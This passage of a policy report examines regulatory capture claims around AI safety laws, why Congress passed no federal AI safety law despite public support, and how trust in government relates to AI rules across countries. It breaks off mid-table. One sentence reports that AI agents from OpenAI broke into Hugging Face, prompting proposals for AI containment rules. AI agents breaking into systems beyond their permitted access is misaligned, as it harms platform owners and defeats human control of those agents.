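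Yew and Judge argue that companies can resist regulation by presenting their safety tests as scientific enough to justify relying on voluntary safety policies but too immature to be the basis of law. More research then makes the voluntary policies look better while legislation is still delayed. In its response to the bill, for example, Anthropic wrote that the immaturity of AI safety testing was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

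A related argument is that a company that influences the definition of "open source" can influence which of its products the law covers. The term suggests collaboration and free research, but people disagree about what it means for an AI model. The AI Alliance, whose members include Meta and IBM, asked for open-source exceptions throughout the California bill.

Yew and Judge say that safety tests and open models may still do some good. Anthropic may also be right that a law specifying particular tests could force companies to keep using them after researchers have found better ones. But that objection is much weaker against a law that requires companies to test their models by the best available methods and publish the results. Asking a company which binding rules it would accept now could help show whether it is using uncertainty as an excuse.

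### David Sacks and Anthropic

In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he thought was damaging startups. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that many startups were its customers and that it had no reason to harm them. He also pointed out that SB 53, a California safety law Anthropic had supported, exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue.

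One of the experts in Wei and colleagues' study had described how a strategy like the one Sacks alleged might work. A large company could ask lawmakers to require what it already does, so that the law costs it little but forces its competitors to spend more. This could be happening whenever a company with an established safety program supports making such programs mandatory. But a company that sincerely wanted its competitors to be safer would do the same thing, so we can't infer its motive from its support for the law.

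The revenue exemption is better evidence because it affects which companies bear the cost of compliance. It makes the claim that SB 53 shuts out startups much less plausible, though the law could still favor Anthropic over large competitors with weaker safety programs. Sacks wanted fewer state AI rules, and his accusation was politically useful because people who believed it would have a reason to oppose laws that restrain every large developer, including Anthropic.

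### The dispute in 2026

By 2026, academics were making both accusations in detail. Dickinson argues that laws written for a new technology tend to protect established companies. In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) think the greater danger is that companies are weakening the law. They identified 27 patterns of industry influence and found 249 instances of them in 100 news articles about events from 2023 to 2025.

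This catalog of what companies have tried is useful, but it can't show how common or successful these methods are, because journalists tend to report the most striking cases and rarely write about a lobbyist whom an official ignored. Most of the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed also feared weak rules, but in early 2024 they thought it was too soon to call US policy captured.

Dickinson's accusation is a reason to be wary of a new AI law, while the accusation by Birhane and colleagues is a reason to be wary of not having one. Someone who believes both and trusts nobody may be unable to decide whether to support a new law. If the existing rules are weak, industry would benefit from that indecision.

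### Does a suspect sponsor change people's minds?

No published experiment seems to have tested whether people turn against an AI safety rule when they learn that an AI company supports it, but the existing evidence suggests the effect might be small. In Verasight's June 2026 poll, 43% of Americans said AI companies propose regulations mainly to serve themselves, yet 89% supported independent review of powerful models before release. At least 32% therefore held both opinions and evidently did not see safety rules in general as a corporate trick, although the question about independent review didn't say who backed the idea.

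Experiments on other subjects have had mixed results. In Kolcava's study, an accusation of greenwashing hardly changed support for laws, while in Dana and Nadler's studies, companies' voluntary action sometimes increased it. None of these experiments tested the accusation that companies were promoting a law for their own benefit, which might worry people more.

Researchers could test this directly by describing the same testing law to everyone and varying only what people read about its supporters and critics. One group would read that OpenAI supported the law, another that independent scientists did, and a third that OpenAI opposed it. A fourth would read that OpenAI supported it and that critics had called this regulatory capture. If support fell only in the fourth group, the cause would be the accusation rather than OpenAI's support. Adding an exemption for small companies to half of the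 descriptions would show whether addressing the accusation changes people's views or whether they reject any law linked to a company.

Even a small effect on the public could matter in a legislature. A lawmaker who already wants to vote against a safety bill can call it a gift to large companies, which sounds better to suspicious voters than saying it would cost those companies money.

### Separating influence from motive

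Reiss (2012) argues that people should stop using capture as an insult and study when close relationships between regulators and industry serve the public. For example, companies can warn officials about a rule's unintended effects. Whether this helps or harms the public is an empirical question, and evidence that a company was involved is not enough to answer it.

| What a critic needs to show | Evidence so far for AI |
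|---|---|
| Companies wanted a particular outcome | Strong: public letters, consultation responses and lobbying |
| They had access to decision-makers | Strong: lobbyist numbers, meetings and hearing witnesses |
| Their efforts changed the outcome | Limited: some requests match final rules, but others often wanted the same thing |
| The change harmed the public | Disputed, because people disagree about what AI regulation should achieve |

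The last row is a serious difficulty because experts disagree about what AI regulation should aim for. The experts Wei and colleagues interviewed named 14 different goals. Preventing harm came up in 15 of the 17 interviews, but no other goal came up in more than seven. Experts would therefore disagree about whether an exemption that promotes innovation at the expense of safety is capture or good policy.

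In 2021, Google asked the EU to make clear that the AI Act did not cover open-source software, arguing that such software was important for innovation. The final law exempts many free and open-source AI systems, though not those in its high-risk category. Yew and Judge present this as a case of companies using the language of open source to escape regulation. But many independent developers also wanted an exemption, and legislators might have agreed with them without Google's help. To show that Google influenced the law, researchers would need to trace the wording through successive drafts and find out who asked for each change. They would also have to argue that the exemption leaves the public worse off before they could call it capture.

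A company's motives matter less to the question of regulatory capture than the public argument about them suggests. A company can support a good law for selfish reasons, or sincerely support one that happens to crush its competitors. Voters who can't tell whether Anthropic supported SB 53 out of conviction or self-interest can still find out what the law requires, which companies it covers and who can enforce it.

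## Why has broad support produced so little binding federal law in the United States?

Large majorities of Americans support AI safety rules, but Congress has not passed a general AI safety law. Cynicism may be part of the reason, since many voters doubt that either party would act. The evidence is clearer for three other causes. The president opposes strict rules, bills have many chances to fail in Congress, and AI safety has rarely decided anyone's vote. Several states passed laws despite similar public distrust.

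### What governments did in 2025 and 2026

Much of the fight in Washington has been over federal preemption, a federal law or policy that bars states from making or enforcing their own AI rules. In May 2025, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a ten-year moratorium on most state AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the moratorium. In November, Republicans again looked for a way to preempt state laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). President Trump demanded a single federal standard that month, but Congress did not pass one.

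Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws on December 11, 2025. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the order told the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge such laws. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. An executive order can't repeal a state law, so the administration has had to rely on lawsuits, funding and pressure. In July 2026, the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal regulation would override a law like Colorado's AI Act wherever the two conflicted. The privacy group EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

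Meanwhile, states passed laws on frontier AI, the most advanced models. California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act followed in December with similar duties. Illinois lawmakers passed a similar bill in 2026, according to FPF's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Colorado, by contrast, replaced its 2024 AI law after the Justice Department and xAI sued over it, before any court had ruled. EPIC said the new version dropped many important safety and testing requirements.

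The federal government also acted on AI safety without a new statute. A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaimed any licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales of sensitive technology abroad, to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) treats this as licensing in practice.

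"Inaction" therefore describes Congress better than it does the federal government as a whole. Officials used strong powers against a company, but no AI safety law defined when they could do so or how the company could object. LawAI criticized the government for improvising with powers that weren't designed for frontier AI, in a commentary that appears to concern the Anthropic case. The Information reported in November 2026 that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. People who distrust the government would have trouble telling from this record whether officials had protected them or favored someone.

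### From opinion to votes

Public support affects legislation only if politicians expect to gain or lose votes over the issue. People have to want a law, care about it when they vote, and see a difference between the candidates. Politicians then have to notice that voters care, and their bill has to pass Congress.

Public support for government action on AI is broad. In the AP-NORC poll of 2,140 adults that Ortutay and Sanders reported in October 2026, about 8 in 10 said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and 64% thought AI was developing too fast.

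AI has mattered less in elections. In Navigator's October poll, only 21% placed it among their top five issues, though that share had tripled since December 2025. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, notes that AI was rarely the headline issue in the midterm campaign. In June, 74% of likely voters told the AI Policy Institute that they expected AI to become a more important political issue, but people can expect this without planning to change their own vote.

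Voting on AI safety is also hard when the parties seem equally unreliable. In the AP-NORC poll, about 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI and nearly 2 in 10 trusted both equally, so the issue gave roughly 6 in 10 no reason to prefer one party. The rest were split between the two, so their preferences partly offset each other. Although 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, only about half of Democrats said their own party was better equipped to handle it.

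Some of this may be cynicism. Stephanie Stewart, a Utah teacher who took part in the poll, wanted more regulation but described politicians in Washington as "weak on doing anything for anyone but themselves". She added that she wouldn't believe Democrats would do better until she saw them act, which is closer to skepticism.

Voters who see no difference between the parties may also be partly right. *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (Rouhandeh, 2026) describes Newsweek's ratings of every member of Congress, from 1 for an AI skeptic to 5 for a booster. The ratings as a whole were largely mixed across party lines, although on data centers Republicans averaged 3.64 and Democrats 1.97.

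Low salience and disbelief together limit how many votes a candidate can gain by promising to act on AI. As a rough illustration, suppose that 21% of voters give AI real weight, which is Navigator's figure. Suppose also, using invented figures, that 50% of those voters believe the promise and that it could change the votes of 10% of the believers. The candidate would then gain about one percentage point (21% × 50% × 10%), enough to matter only in a close race.

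If growing cynicism cut *c* to 25%, the gain from promising action would fall to half a point. But at December 2025's salience of about 7%, the gain would be only a third of a point even with *c* at 50%. Removing all disbelief would double the gain, while the rise in salience during 2026 would have tripled it. Cynicism can weaken politicians' incentives, but low salience probably weakened them more in 2025.

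### What did the midterms show?

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) reports that voter anger over data centers helped shape some key races. The elections were also the first with heavy spending by AI super PACs, political groups that can spend unlimited money as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. These groups spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats, according to *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (Sataua, 2026).

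Two networks supplied much of this money. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one national standard that overrides state laws. Its main donors include investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI president Greg Brockman. Public First wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

The most expensive contest between Leading the Future and Public First was a June Democratic primary in New York City. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost. *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) points out that the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Voters could not choose between supporting safety rules and opposing them, so Bores's loss is not a clear warning to politicians who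 regulate AI.

The table shows some of the general election races that these groups entered.

| Race | Candidate and AI-funded support | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Darline Graham (R): $4.8 million from Leading the Future's Republican arm and a pro-data center group | Lost, 46.7% to 51.1% |
| Nebraska Senate | Pete Ricketts (R): about $274,000 from Public First | Won, 50.3% to 43.7% |
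| Florida's 25th District | Jared Moskowitz (D): about $260,000 from Leading the Future | Won, 51.5% to 46.4% |
| Florida's 25th District | Scott Singer (R): about $857,000 from Public First | Lost to Moskowitz |
| Montana's 1st District | Aaron Flint (R): about $590,000 from Leading the Future | Conceded, trailing 45.7% to 51.5% |

*Selected races reported by Sataua. Figures for Montana are from the day after the election.*

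Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and won a Senate seat in a conservative state. But Democrats did well in many places in 2026, and Graham might have lost even without any AI money. In Florida, the candidate the light-regulation network supported beat the one the pro-safety network supported. In these races, party explains the results better than a candidate's position on AI does.

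Little of the money went to contested general elections, which would have tested voters' views. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to such races. The two networks had spent $50.7 million on primaries, including $21.3 million on Bores's race. Observers Sledge interviewed thought the groups had held back because they realized how unpopular AI had become. That is plausible. Leading the Future wasn't short of money, as it still had more than $20 million when the cycle ended.

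Supporting candidates in safe seats also makes a group look powerful. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, advertised a success rate of about 92%. Its candidates had won all 74 races in which they were favored, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. White thinks that much of such groups' influence comes from lawmakers' fear of them. If so, their spending could have discouraged AI bills before the election without changing many votes. The 2026 results should have reduced that fear, but legislators may still want to avoid $8 million of hostile advertising.

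Voters had a more direct say on data centers, rejecting them in 40 of 41 ballot measures on election night, as Stan reports. Places that hold such votes probably have unusually strong opposition, so the results don't measure national opinion.

### Do cynical people stay out of politics?

According to the inaction hypothesis, people think action is futile, stop participating, and so give politicians no reason to act. Examples of the first step are easy to find. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who feared that AI would take his job, told the Associated Press that he had no way to control it. In Verasight's May poll, 78% of respondents said they had little or no say over AI.

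Political scientists distinguish trust in government from political efficacy, the belief that one can influence it. In *Power and Discontent* (1968), the sociologist William Gamson argued that people are easiest to mobilize when they distrust the government but believe they can influence it. They have a grievance and a reason to think that acting on it will work, while cynics who feel powerless have only the grievance. A campaign that persuades people that AI companies are dishonest could therefore increase or reduce participation, depending on whether it also gives them something useful to do.

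Distrust may also change how people participate in politics. *A Comparative Analysis of the Relation Between Political Trust and Forms of Political Participation in Europe* (Hooghe and Marien, 2013) found that Europeans with more political trust participated more through official channels, such as contacting politicians, while those with less trust participated more in activities such as protests and boycotts. If Americans behave similarly, members of Congress may hear less from distrustful people even when those people are politically active.

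Turnout in American elections can rise a great deal without any recovery in trust. It rose from about 37% of eligible voters in the 2014 midterms to about 50% in 2018, although in Pew's surveys no more than about a quarter of Americans trusted the federal government in those years. These turnout totals don't show whether distrustful people voted less than others.

Even a fairly large turnout gap would barely change what voters want. Suppose that 45% of adults distrust both AI companies and regulators, and that 45% of this group votes, compared with 55% of everyone else. The distrustful group would make up 40% of voters. If 90% of them supported safety standards and 80% of other people did, support would be 84.5% among adults and 84.0% among voters. Lower turnout among distrustful adults therefore can't explain why Congress ignores a majority of that size.

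Lower participation between elections could matter more, because few people contact their representatives. If people who distrust both sides were half as likely as others to write, the number of letters would fall by a little over a fifth. A legislator who would otherwise receive five letters about AI for every hundred about health care might not notice receiving four. The legislator's view of the issue would depend mainly on how few people write about AI at all.

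Cynicism may make supporters of AI safety rules less politically active, but no published study appears to have followed them to see whether the cynical ones vote, donate or write to officials less. The ballot measures on data centers suggest that distrust sometimes makes people more active.

### Where bills stop

*Congress is under pressure to act on AI* (McDaniel, 2026) reported that lawmakers had become more willing to regulate AI by September 2026. House committees had approved many proposals, but *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none had reached the House floor. Ignorance of public opinion is unlikely to explain the inaction, since members had already written the bills and voted for them in committee. Party leaders decide which bills get a floor vote, and they had little to gain from bringing up a bill that divided their members or that the president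 might reject.

The main frontier AI proposal, the Great American AI Act, came from Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Their June draft combined federal safety duties with a three-year ban on certain state AI laws. On June 16, more than 200 state legislators asked Congress to remove the ban, as Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026) reports. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans. In the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*, Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a critic of large technology companies, said that the draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling".

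In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. It would require the largest developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and undergo independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The government could also restrict a model that posed an imminent risk of catastrophe, with fines of up to $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). The developer could request a quick hearing where the government would have to justify its order. The bill would go well beyond voluntary review and give a company in Anthropic's position a clear way to object.

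The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adding new duties for AI developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting. On November 19, Trahan called instead for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that protect people more than the federal law does. Suppose the federal law gave a developer three days to report a serious incident and a state gave it one. The developer would have to meet the state's deadline under floor preemption, but would have three days everywhere under the FRONTIER Act's approach.

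Distrust could delay federal legislation by leading even politically active people to reject a compromise. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, half of voters would let states regulate AI until Congress passes a law. Many of them might accept a federal standard that replaced state laws if they believed the government would enforce it. But someone who expects the federal rules to be weak has good reason to keep the state laws, and the industry has less reason to accept federal duties that don't replace state ones.

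So far, this is only a possible explanation. The state legislators who signed the letter also wanted to keep their own powers, and Haworth objected to specific losses in child safety and civil rights law. They might have opposed the draft even if they had trusted Congress.

The new Congress will start in January 2027 with Democratic majorities in both chambers. Axios suggested in June that a Democratic House would probably prefer the party's own AI framework to the Obernolte–Trahan bill. Any bill would still need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) hopes that the threat of a veto will lead to lighter regulation, but it could also lead to no law at all.

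### Are other explanations better?

Industry money is a weaker explanation than it seems. Leading the Future launched in August 2025, a month after the Senate had rejected the moratorium on state laws, and Congress had already gone years without passing an AI safety law. The group's donors want a national standard that overrides state laws, and if the industry controlled Congress, they would probably have one by now. However, lobbying can stop a bill even when it can't get one passed, and companies opposed to new safety duties benefit from a stalemate wherever no state law applies.

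A system with many veto points tends to produce a stalemate. A bill normally needs majorities in both chambers, 60 votes to end debate in the Senate and the president's signature. These hurdles help explain why neither strict federal rules nor a ban on state rules became law. Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*, argues that even preemption needs support from both parties. But procedure did not defeat the 2025 moratorium. Republicans had put it in a budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate, and nearly every senator voted to remove it.

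Trump's opposition is the clearest obstacle in 2025 and 2026. He has resisted slowing AI development, used an executive order against state laws and asked Congress for minimal regulation. A hostile president also discourages legislators from spending time on a bill he may veto. A sympathetic president would probably help but would not be enough, since Congress also passed no general AI safety law under Joe Biden, whose administration wanted more safety testing.

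Competition with China gives Trump and some legislators a reason to oppose restrictions. The public seems to care less about it. In the AP-NORC poll, somewhat fewer than half of Americans thought it highly important for the government to compete with China on AI, while about 8 in 10 thought it highly important to keep AI under human control. Competition with China is also a better argument against a long pause than against publishing safety tests, because publishing tests would slow companies down much less.

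The Take It Down Act is further evidence that distrust alone does not explain the lack of binding federal law. The act, which Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires websites to remove them quickly. Congress passed it almost unanimously at a time of low trust in government. The harm was easy to understand, and the president and several large technology companies supported the bill. Frontier AI safety has had none of these advantages to the same degree.

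Distrust also changed too little to explain the changes in Congress. The share of Americans who lacked confidence in the government to regulate AI rose by only five points between 2024 and 2026. AI became a more prominent issue during 2026, and agents from OpenAI broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) describes how that incident prompted Representative Suhas Subramanyam to push for new rules on containing AI models. His reaction seems better explained by AI's prominence and by events than by a slow loss of trust. Constant cynicism could still make every bill harder to pass, and we can't tell from the record how Congress would have acted if the public had been more trusting.

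### Why could states act?

California and New York passed their laws without waiting for public trust to recover. People there used the same AI products and read much of the same news about the companies as other Americans. The comparison isn't perfect, because Americans generally trust their state governments more than the federal government. Even so, the two states' laws show that widespread cynicism about AI companies is not enough to prevent binding rules.

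California, New York and Illinois had fewer obstacles than Congress. Democrats controlled the legislature and the governor's office in all three, and ordinary bills did not need a supermajority like the 60 votes that most bills need in the US Senate. Governors still limited what became law. Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in 2024 and signed the narrower SB 53 a year later. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, negotiated changes that brought the RAISE Act closer to the California law. Both states' laws are binding, but weaker than some legislators had wanted.

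State legislators don't need many voters to care about AI to pass a law if nobody powerful is determined to stop them. SB 53 and the RAISE Act put their main duties on a few very large developers, some of which already did much of what the laws required. Colorado's original law covered many more businesses, including those that used AI to make decisions about jobs and loans, so it had more potential opponents within the state. It also faced lawsuits from xAI and the federal government.

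## Do countries that trust their regulators adopt stricter AI rules?

Trust in government is a poor guide to how strictly a country regulates AI. Singaporeans are unusually likely to trust their government to regulate AI, but the government relies mainly on voluntary guidance. Americans are much less trusting, and Congress has passed no general AI safety law. Greeks are even less trusting than Americans, yet they live under the European Union's AI Act, one of the world's strictest AI laws.

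Most research on attitudes toward AI can't be used to compare countries. Only about 10% of the 251 studies that Biały and colleagues reviewed covered several countries. Three large surveys from 2024 and 2025 do, but their results for the same country often conflict.

### How much do people trust their own governments on AI?

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* includes an Ipsos survey of 23,216 adults in 30 countries, conducted from March 21 to April 4, 2025. On average, 54% trusted their government to regulate AI responsibly. Trust was highest in Singapore (81%) and lowest in the United States (31%).

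Pew asked people in 25 countries a similar question in early 2025. *How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports that a median of 55% trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively. Trust ranged from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. The United States, at 44%, ranked above five other countries, including Japan and Italy.

The overall figures from Ipsos and Pew almost match, but many of the national figures don't. In Germany, 49% trusted the government in the Ipsos survey and 70% trusted the country in Pew's. In Argentina, the shares were 61% and 33%. Across the 21 countries in both surveys, the results have a correlation of only about 0.3, so a country's rank in one survey is a poor predictor of its rank in the other.

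Wording may explain part of this. Ipsos asked about "government" and Pew about the country, and Americans seem to trust "the U.S." more than "the US government". But that effect would make Pew's figures higher everywhere, and in Argentina, Mexico, Brazil and Italy they were at least 12 points lower than Ipsos's.

How pollsters reached people also matters. Ipsos interviewed people mostly online, whereas Pew interviewed them face to face in most of the poorer countries and by telephone in most of the richer ones. Online samples in poorer countries tend to overrepresent young, urban and educated people. If such people are more positive about AI policy, that would explain the high Ipsos figures in Latin America, but not the result in India, where Ipsos found less trust than Pew did (65% against 89%).

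The third survey, by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, shows how large the problem could be. It questioned about 48,000 people in 47 countries, all online. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports that 69% of people with high incomes thought existing AI regulation was adequate, compared with 28% of people with low incomes. A sample with equal numbers of each would give an overall figure of about 49%, but if the population had four low earners for every high earner, the true figure would be about 36%. Differences between countries remained after the researchers adjusted for age and education, but those adjustments would not fully correct for income.

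High trust in a regulator can also reflect enthusiasm for AI. In 19 of the countries Pew surveyed, people who were more excited than concerned about AI were more likely to trust their country to regulate it. In Greece, 51% of people who were mainly excited had this trust, compared with 16% of those who were mainly concerned. Supporters of the governing party were also more trusting in most countries, so the partisan pattern in the United States is not unusual.

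### Five approaches to regulation

The table compares levels of trust and AI laws in Singapore, the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China. Germany and Greece represent the EU because they had the highest and lowest trust among the nine members Pew surveyed.

| Country | Trust government on AI (Ipsos, 2025) | Trust country on AI (Pew, 2025) | Existing AI rules adequate (Melbourne/KPMG, 2024) | Main approach |
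|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 81% | – | 52% | Voluntary guidance |
| United States | 31% | 44% | 29% | Some state laws, little binding federal law |
| Germany | 49% | 70% | 33% | EU AI Act |
| Greece | – | 22% | 35% | EU AI Act |
| United Kingdom | 39% | 57% | 33% | Existing regulators, no general AI law |
| China | – | – | 69% | Binding, state-led rules |

*A dash means that the survey has no published figure for that country.*

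Singapore's model framework for governing AI and its testing toolkit, AI Verify, are both voluntary for companies. It has binding rules in narrower areas, such as deepfakes of election candidates. *Trust as a Strategic Asset* (2025), a report from RSIS, a Singaporean school of international studies, found widespread support for regulating AI, along with trust in the national government, universities and military to oversee it. Public opposition to regulation therefore doesn't explain Singapore's light approach. One possible explanation is that companies follow official guidance because they know the government could quickly turn it into law. Singapore also wants to attract AI companies, which gives it a reason to avoid strict rules whatever the public thinks.

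The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The act bans some uses of AI and places duties on providers of high-risk systems, such as systems that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Most of the high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect that July, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The EU has passed a strict law, but some of its most demanding parts don't apply yet.

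The delay could be a case of corrosive capture, since companies had lobbied for it. But the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were also late, which gave officials a reason to wait even without lobbying. The trust surveys don't help decide between these explanations, because all three predate the amendment.

National trust can't explain why the AI Act is strict, since the same law covers Germany, where trust is high, and Greece, where it is low. Some people may support EU rules because they distrust their own government. Only 22% of Greeks trusted their country to regulate AI, while 38% trusted the EU. But in Poland, more people trusted their country (53%) than the EU (44%). And only 43% of supporters of the right-wing populist party Alternative for Germany trusted the EU on AI, compared with 78% of other Germans.

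**The United Kingdom** has strong public demand for rules but no frontier AI law. In Lundgren and Tallberg's seven-country experiment, Britons had the strongest preference for safety over innovation. Labour won the 2024 election after promising binding rules for the few companies that build the most powerful models. But the King's Speech of May 13, 2026, which set out the government's legislative plans, included no AI bill (IAPP, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda but no AI bill*, 2026). The government chose to deal with AI through laws for particular sectors. It also planned powers to let businesses test new products, including AI, in controlled settings (DLA Piper, *The King's Speech 2026*, 2026).

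Britain lacks one of the main American obstacles to passing an AI law. A bill in Congress can fail at many points, whereas a British government with a large majority in the House of Commons can pass most bills it wants. Labour had such a majority and still did not include an AI bill in its program. A popular safety law can therefore fail to pass even when the government has the votes for it.

**China** has required many providers of public generative AI services to undergo security assessments and register their algorithms since 2023. Lundgren and Tallberg describe its approach as combining rapid innovation with state-led risk management. The rules restrict political content as well as protect users, so a strict Chinese rule is not always a safety measure. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, at least 65% of Chinese respondents had moderate or high confidence in their government to develop and use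 AI in the public's interest. This finding does not cover confidence in the government's regulation of companies, and respondents may have hesitated to criticize the government to a pollster.

### Does distrust go with stricter rules?

Among the countries compared here, some with high public trust have strict AI rules and others have soft ones, and the same is true of those with low trust. If distrust led countries to regulate strictly, the United States and the United Kingdom would have tougher AI laws than Singapore and China, but of these four only Singapore fits that prediction well. The opposite idea, that governments need public trust before they can regulate, fits China, Germany and the United States, but not Singapore or Greece.

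The hypothesis that cynicism leads to inaction fits the United States and the United Kingdom better, since people there want rules that national legislators have not passed. But Singapore also has few binding rules, and trust there is high. Weak law alone therefore does not show that cynicism has stalled regulation or helped industry capture it.

Distrust seems more closely related to public demand for AI regulation than to the rules governments adopt. Ipsos and Pew both measured trust in six of the seven countries that Lundgren and Tallberg surveyed, all except China. Agreement that AI requires regulation was generally lower where trust was higher, with a correlation of about −0.9 using the Ipsos figures and −0.7 using Pew's. This roughly matches the prediction of Aghion and colleagues' model, although the model is mainly about distrust of strangers and businesses.

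With only six countries, a single one can change the result. Indians were very trusting and the least convinced that AI needs regulation. Without India, the correlation with Pew's figures shrinks to about −0.3. China had the strongest agreement of the seven countries in the experiment, and reported trust there is high, so including it would weaken the pattern further.

Even a firm pattern between countries would not show that distrustful individuals want more regulation, and Lundgren and Tallberg found no clear sign that they do. Enthusiasm for AI could make Indians both more trusting of regulators and less worried about the lack of rules, without either opinion affecting the other. Patterns between countries can also differ from patterns among individuals. In the OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026), optimism about governments' use of AI was more closely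 linked to trust in public institutions among individuals than between countries.

Public demand for some AI rules hardly depends on trust in government. Ipsos' *Conflicting Global Perceptions around AI present Mixed Signals for Brands* (2025) reports that 79% of people worldwide think companies should have to disclose when they use AI. Stanford HAI notes that people shared this view in all 30 countries, from the most trusting to the least.

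Five cases aren't enough to establish how trust affects law, because the countries differ in too many other ways. The largest AI companies are American, so strict US rules would burden a major domestic industry. China has no competitive national elections in which voters could demand a law. The trust that Ipsos and Pew measured also can't have caused the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, four years before the surveys. A better study would measure trust in many countries before their legislatures acted, then compare specific duties, such as a requirement that developers test their models, instead of calling whole countries strict or lax.

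### Do rules create trust once a country adopts them?

Good rules could also make people more trusting. In the Melbourne/KPMG survey, people who thought AI regulation was adequate were much more likely to trust AI systems (a correlation of 0.67) and to have confidence in organizations that use AI (0.51). Gillespie and colleagues conclude that safeguards and confidence in institutions are the strongest driver of trust in AI.

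Their data can't establish this. Someone who likes AI may assume that the rules are fine because they see little to worry about. About 43% of respondents considered the rules in their country adequate, but only 17% were aware of any law, regulation or policy on AI, so at least a quarter of all respondents must have approved of the rules without knowing of any.

Survey trends give no sign that new laws reassure people. The Melbourne team surveyed 17 countries in both 2022 and 2024 and found no change in the average rating of existing AI rules. The largest fall was in Germany, where the share of people who considered the rules adequate dropped from 41% to 31% while the EU was adopting the AI Act. News about the law may have alerted Germans to risks they had not considered, or they may have become more worried as AI spread.

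People in the EU were also hardly more satisfied with AI rules than people in other rich countries. The average share who considered the rules adequate was 38% in the 22 EU members surveyed and 35% in 11 rich countries outside the EU. This comparison is too early to be a fair test of the AI Act, because few of its duties applied at the time. It would be worth repeating once regulators have enforced the high-risk rules for a few years.

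A law is unlikely to reassure people who have never heard of it. Awareness of any AI law or policy ranged from 5% in the Czech Republic to 49% in China, and was 24% in Singapore. In China, 69% thought the rules were adequate, compared with 51% in Norway, where awareness was also fairly high at 32%. Censorship and social pressure could have raised the Chinese figure, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of awareness.

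The Melbourne researchers asked people directly whether various safeguards would make them more willing to trust an AI system. On average, 83% agreed, including 84% for laws or policies on responsible use and 74% for checks by an independent third party. But people were only predicting their own reactions, and it is easy to agree that each safeguard in a list sounds reassuring. These questions also measured trust in AI systems, not in the officials who regulate them.

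In Devine's British experiments, stories about officials' conduct changed people's trust, but in Hetherington and Rudolph's American research, news of government successes barely affected it. Researchers could run a similar experiment on AI oversight in an EU country. One group would read nothing about regulation, a second would read what the AI Act requires, and a third would also read that a regulator had fined a company for breaking it. If only the third group became more trusting, that would suggest people care about enforcement rather than the existence of a law. The researchers should measure trust in regulators and in companies separately, because a fine might raise one and lower the other.

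### Would more trust lead to stricter rules?

Even if a government could raise trust, the effect on AI safety policy would depend on whom people came to trust. In the 2023 American survey by Bullock and colleagues, trust in government was associated with more support for slowing AI, and trust in companies was associated with less. An event that raised both equally might therefore barely change public demand for slowing AI.

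The table applies that survey's estimates to four invented events, each of which changes the relevant kind of trust by half a standard deviation.

| Event | Trust in companies | Trust in government | Change in support for slowing AI |
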